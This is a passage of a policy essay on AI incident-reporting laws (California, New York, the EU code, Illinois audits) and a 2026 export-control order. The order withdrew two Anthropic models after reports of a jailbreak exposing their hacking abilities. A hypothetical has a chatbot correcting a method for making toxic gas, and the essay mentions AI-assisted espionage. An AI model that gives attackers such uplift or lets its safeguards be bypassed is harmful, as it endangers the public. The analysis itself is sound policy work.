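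A company can't use this exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot, since that is also a foundation model. The meaning of "substantially similar form" is less clear. GAO found that chatbots had turned old information into attack plans within hours. If a plan combines public facts from 40 web pages but the plan itself isn't public, the law does not settle whether the exclusion applies. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not help a company whose agent had carried out the attack itself.

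### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a man releases a toxic gas in a railway station and seriously injures 60 people. Police arrest him the next day. The company whose chatbot he used searches its logs and finds that three weeks earlier its model had corrected an important mistake in one method for making the gas. But he had notes on several methods, and nobody yet knows which one he used. The company can show that its model gave him relevant help, but not that he used that help in the attack.

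The number of victims meets California's threshold, and correcting the method may well count as expert-level help. The company would then have to consider whether the correction was publicly accessible in a similar form. If the man used a different method, the model contributed nothing to the injuries, whether or not the correction was public. The 15 days run from when the company discovers an incident, but the law doesn't specify how sure the company must be that one occurred. A cautious company would report, while a less cautious one could argue that it had discovered only a possible incident and wait for the police to identify the method.

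New York's law gives a company less time to wait, because the 72 hours can begin before the company has reached a conclusion. The log and the arrest might not be enough to support a reasonable belief that the model contributed. If the police then announced that they found residue matching the corrected method, the company would find it much harder to argue that it had no such belief. The law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, so reporting the incident doesn't mean accepting the blame.

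The case for filing a report is clearest under the European code. The report would be due within 15 days of the company learning that its model was involved, or 10 if someone died. Suspicion is enough if it is reasonably likely to be right, and the code calls for companies to record what they don't yet know. The company could describe the log, state that it doesn't know which method the man used, and update the report at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it would have to submit a final report analysing which outputs led to the harm and whether any safeguards failed.

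None of the texts states its standard as a probability. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the man used the corrected method, it may have a reasonable suspicion in Europe but not a reasonable belief in New York. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the European code leaves open.

The number of victims affects the duty to report more than the evidence does. Under the most natural reading of both state laws, the company would have nothing to report if the gas had injured 12 people instead of 60, even with a confession that the model's correction made the attack possible. Europe's code would still apply. If the police had arrested the man before he released the gas, none of the three would clearly require a report. Such an event is a "near miss" under the code, which calls for information about near misses only as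 part of a report on a serious incident.

The state laws would also have missed most of the best-known cases. The shooting at Florida State killed or wounded eight people, and it involved neither an autonomous model nor any of the listed weapons. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the hackers approved important steps themselves, and nobody has reported $1 billion in damage. The Palisades fire destroyed thousands of homes, but ChatGPT did none of the three things on California's list. The European code could cover the shooting and the espionage campaign if they happened in its jurisdiction today and the company at least suspected a causal link.

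Both state laws give a company 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A log of someone planning to shoot people next week is not a critical safety incident, so these laws don't require the company to tell anyone about it.

### What the reports will be worth as evidence

A company that never compares its logs with the news will find fewer incidents. The European AI Office's code therefore commits companies to reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The state laws require large developers to publish how they identify incidents, but don't require any particular search method.

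Because Europe's standard of belief for reporting is low, a count of reports can overstate how often AI helped attackers. If companies report ten incidents, and each has a 40% chance of involving AI help that the attacker used, only about four will have involved such help. An official who announced ten AI-assisted attacks would be giving two and a half times the likely number. Early reports are still useful, because investigators need to hear about a possible link while evidence still exists, but the totals should separate links that companies have established from those they suspect.

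Outsiders will see little detail from incident reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. CalMatters (2025) reports that California legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with redactions to protect what companies call trade secrets. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised, combined summary each year from 2027, and New York's office will do so from 2028. If only two or three incidents qualify in a year, a summary that leaves out the companies and circumstances won't let anyone check whether AI made a difference.

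The penalties are also small. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, which is less than 0.2% of its revenue. New York can impose up to $3 million for later violations. Smaller developers of the most powerful models have the same duty to report, but the penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

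### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, with definitions modelled on California's and New York's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. The annual audit requirement starts in January 2028.

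Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text under consideration before final passage, also gave auditors access to unredacted versions of what companies publish, though companies could require auditors to read the material on site and take no copies.

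This partly answers the complaint that AI companies mark their own work, but the auditor's job is only to check compliance. If a company's safety policy promises to test whether a model gives beginners uplift, an auditor can find out whether the company ran the test and followed its own rules afterwards. The auditor has no duty to decide whether the policy's threshold is sensible, so a company with a vague threshold could pass the audit every year as long as staff applied it as written.

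### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use the models. The company said it could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

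The government did not publish the letter or explain its reasons at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The available information comes from later legal analysis, news reports, Anthropic and an official's testimony to Congress.

Mayer Brown reports that the letter gave two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the technology. These grounds describe a danger but don't establish that anyone had misused the models.

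Another US company reportedly prompted the order by telling senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this when members of Congress questioned him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of how risky it would be for the model to spread.

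When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a different part of the department. He didn't describe any test or result. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said no such review was required.

Anthropic said that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models had it too. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over "a narrow potential jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards) (Fortune, 2026). It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by the leading companies.

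Finding a jailbreak, like the covert tests, shows that help was available. Judging how much danger the two models added would require knowing what the jailbreak let people do, how reliably it worked, and whether a foreign intelligence service could already do the same with its own staff or another model. Anthropic's point about other models is relevant to the last question but doesn't settle it. The same jailbreak is more dangerous in a model that can find serious software flaws than in one that can't, and these were Anthropic's most capable models.

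Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but it calls using that concern to restrict every foreigner in every country unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. A court could rule on that argument without deciding how dangerous the models were.

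The government began to relax the order on 26 June, when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026) says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

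The quick reversal is weak evidence about whether the order was justified. The government might have lifted it because Anthropic fixed a serious weakness, because officials found the weakness had never been serious, or because both sides wanted the dispute to end.

Officials had good reason not to publish instructions for a jailbreak. GAO withheld its prompts for the same reason, but it still described how it ran its tests, who judged the results and what it had not checked. The Commerce Department could have published a similar account. It could also have made the order expire after a few weeks unless an independent body confirmed the danger, which would have made it easier to accept an emergency order based on thin evidence.

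Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, under a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts", and did not argue that a government should wait for an attack. The process that has followed isn't public either. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't take part.

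### How much evidence should come first

Researchers have argued about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that scientific understanding should inform the rules and that the rules should speed up the production of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned and some of the same researchers helped to write, takes a similar view. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. The report points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

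The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a good argument for their position. Outside experts and forecasters had expected a much larger gain than its results made plausible, so a law based on their forecasts would have been based on a mistake. Similarly, a legislator who believed the withdrawn ransomware paper's claim that AI was behind 80% of attacks might have neglected stolen passwords and unpatched software.

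Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had already set out the dangers of this approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, responding to earlier calls for evidence before regulation. They accept that evidence is valuable but worry that a very high standard leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. They also note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

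AI companies are in a stronger position than most to say that nobody has proved their products dangerous, because they hold so much of the evidence. A company that controls the logs, the unrestricted models and the internal test results can say this truthfully while being the only one able to find out whether its product is dangerous. Families of shooting victims face the same problem when they sue.

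Waiting can also make the evidence useless. A legislator who waited for RAND's first hacking trial and relied on it would have been wrong within months, once newer agents had solved every challenge. Casper and colleagues are right that requiring conclusive trials would often mean regulating models people no longer use.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want companies to disclose more about their safety practices, outside researchers to test models, and someone to collect reports of harm after release. Casper and colleagues argue that producing evidence should be the first aim of AI regulation, and list 15 goals that would help. A duty to report is also easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban, because if the danger turns out to be small, reporting will have taken some staff time without depriving anyone of a useful product.

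SB 53 puts much of this agreement into law. In it, the California Legislature cites the California report and states that voluntary disclosures have been too inconsistent. But the law's threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the state will collect almost nothing about smaller attacks, which are far more common and could show how AI's contribution is changing. Lowering the threshold for confidential reports would produce more evidence without restricting any model.

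People still disagree about what a government should do before it has the evidence. Those who fear a catastrophe will want restrictions in the meantime, as in June, and those who fear bad rules that are hard to repeal will want to wait. Reporting duties don't settle this disagreement, but they shorten the wait for evidence.

Congress plans to take a smaller step by holding a hearing in January 2027. A senator promised hearings after GAO published its covert tests, Mascaro reported. The tests were evidence of availability, not of uplift, but that is enough to justify asking questions. Senators could ask GAO for the missing comparison with a search engine, and ask the companies how many users with similar requests they find each month and what happens to those users.
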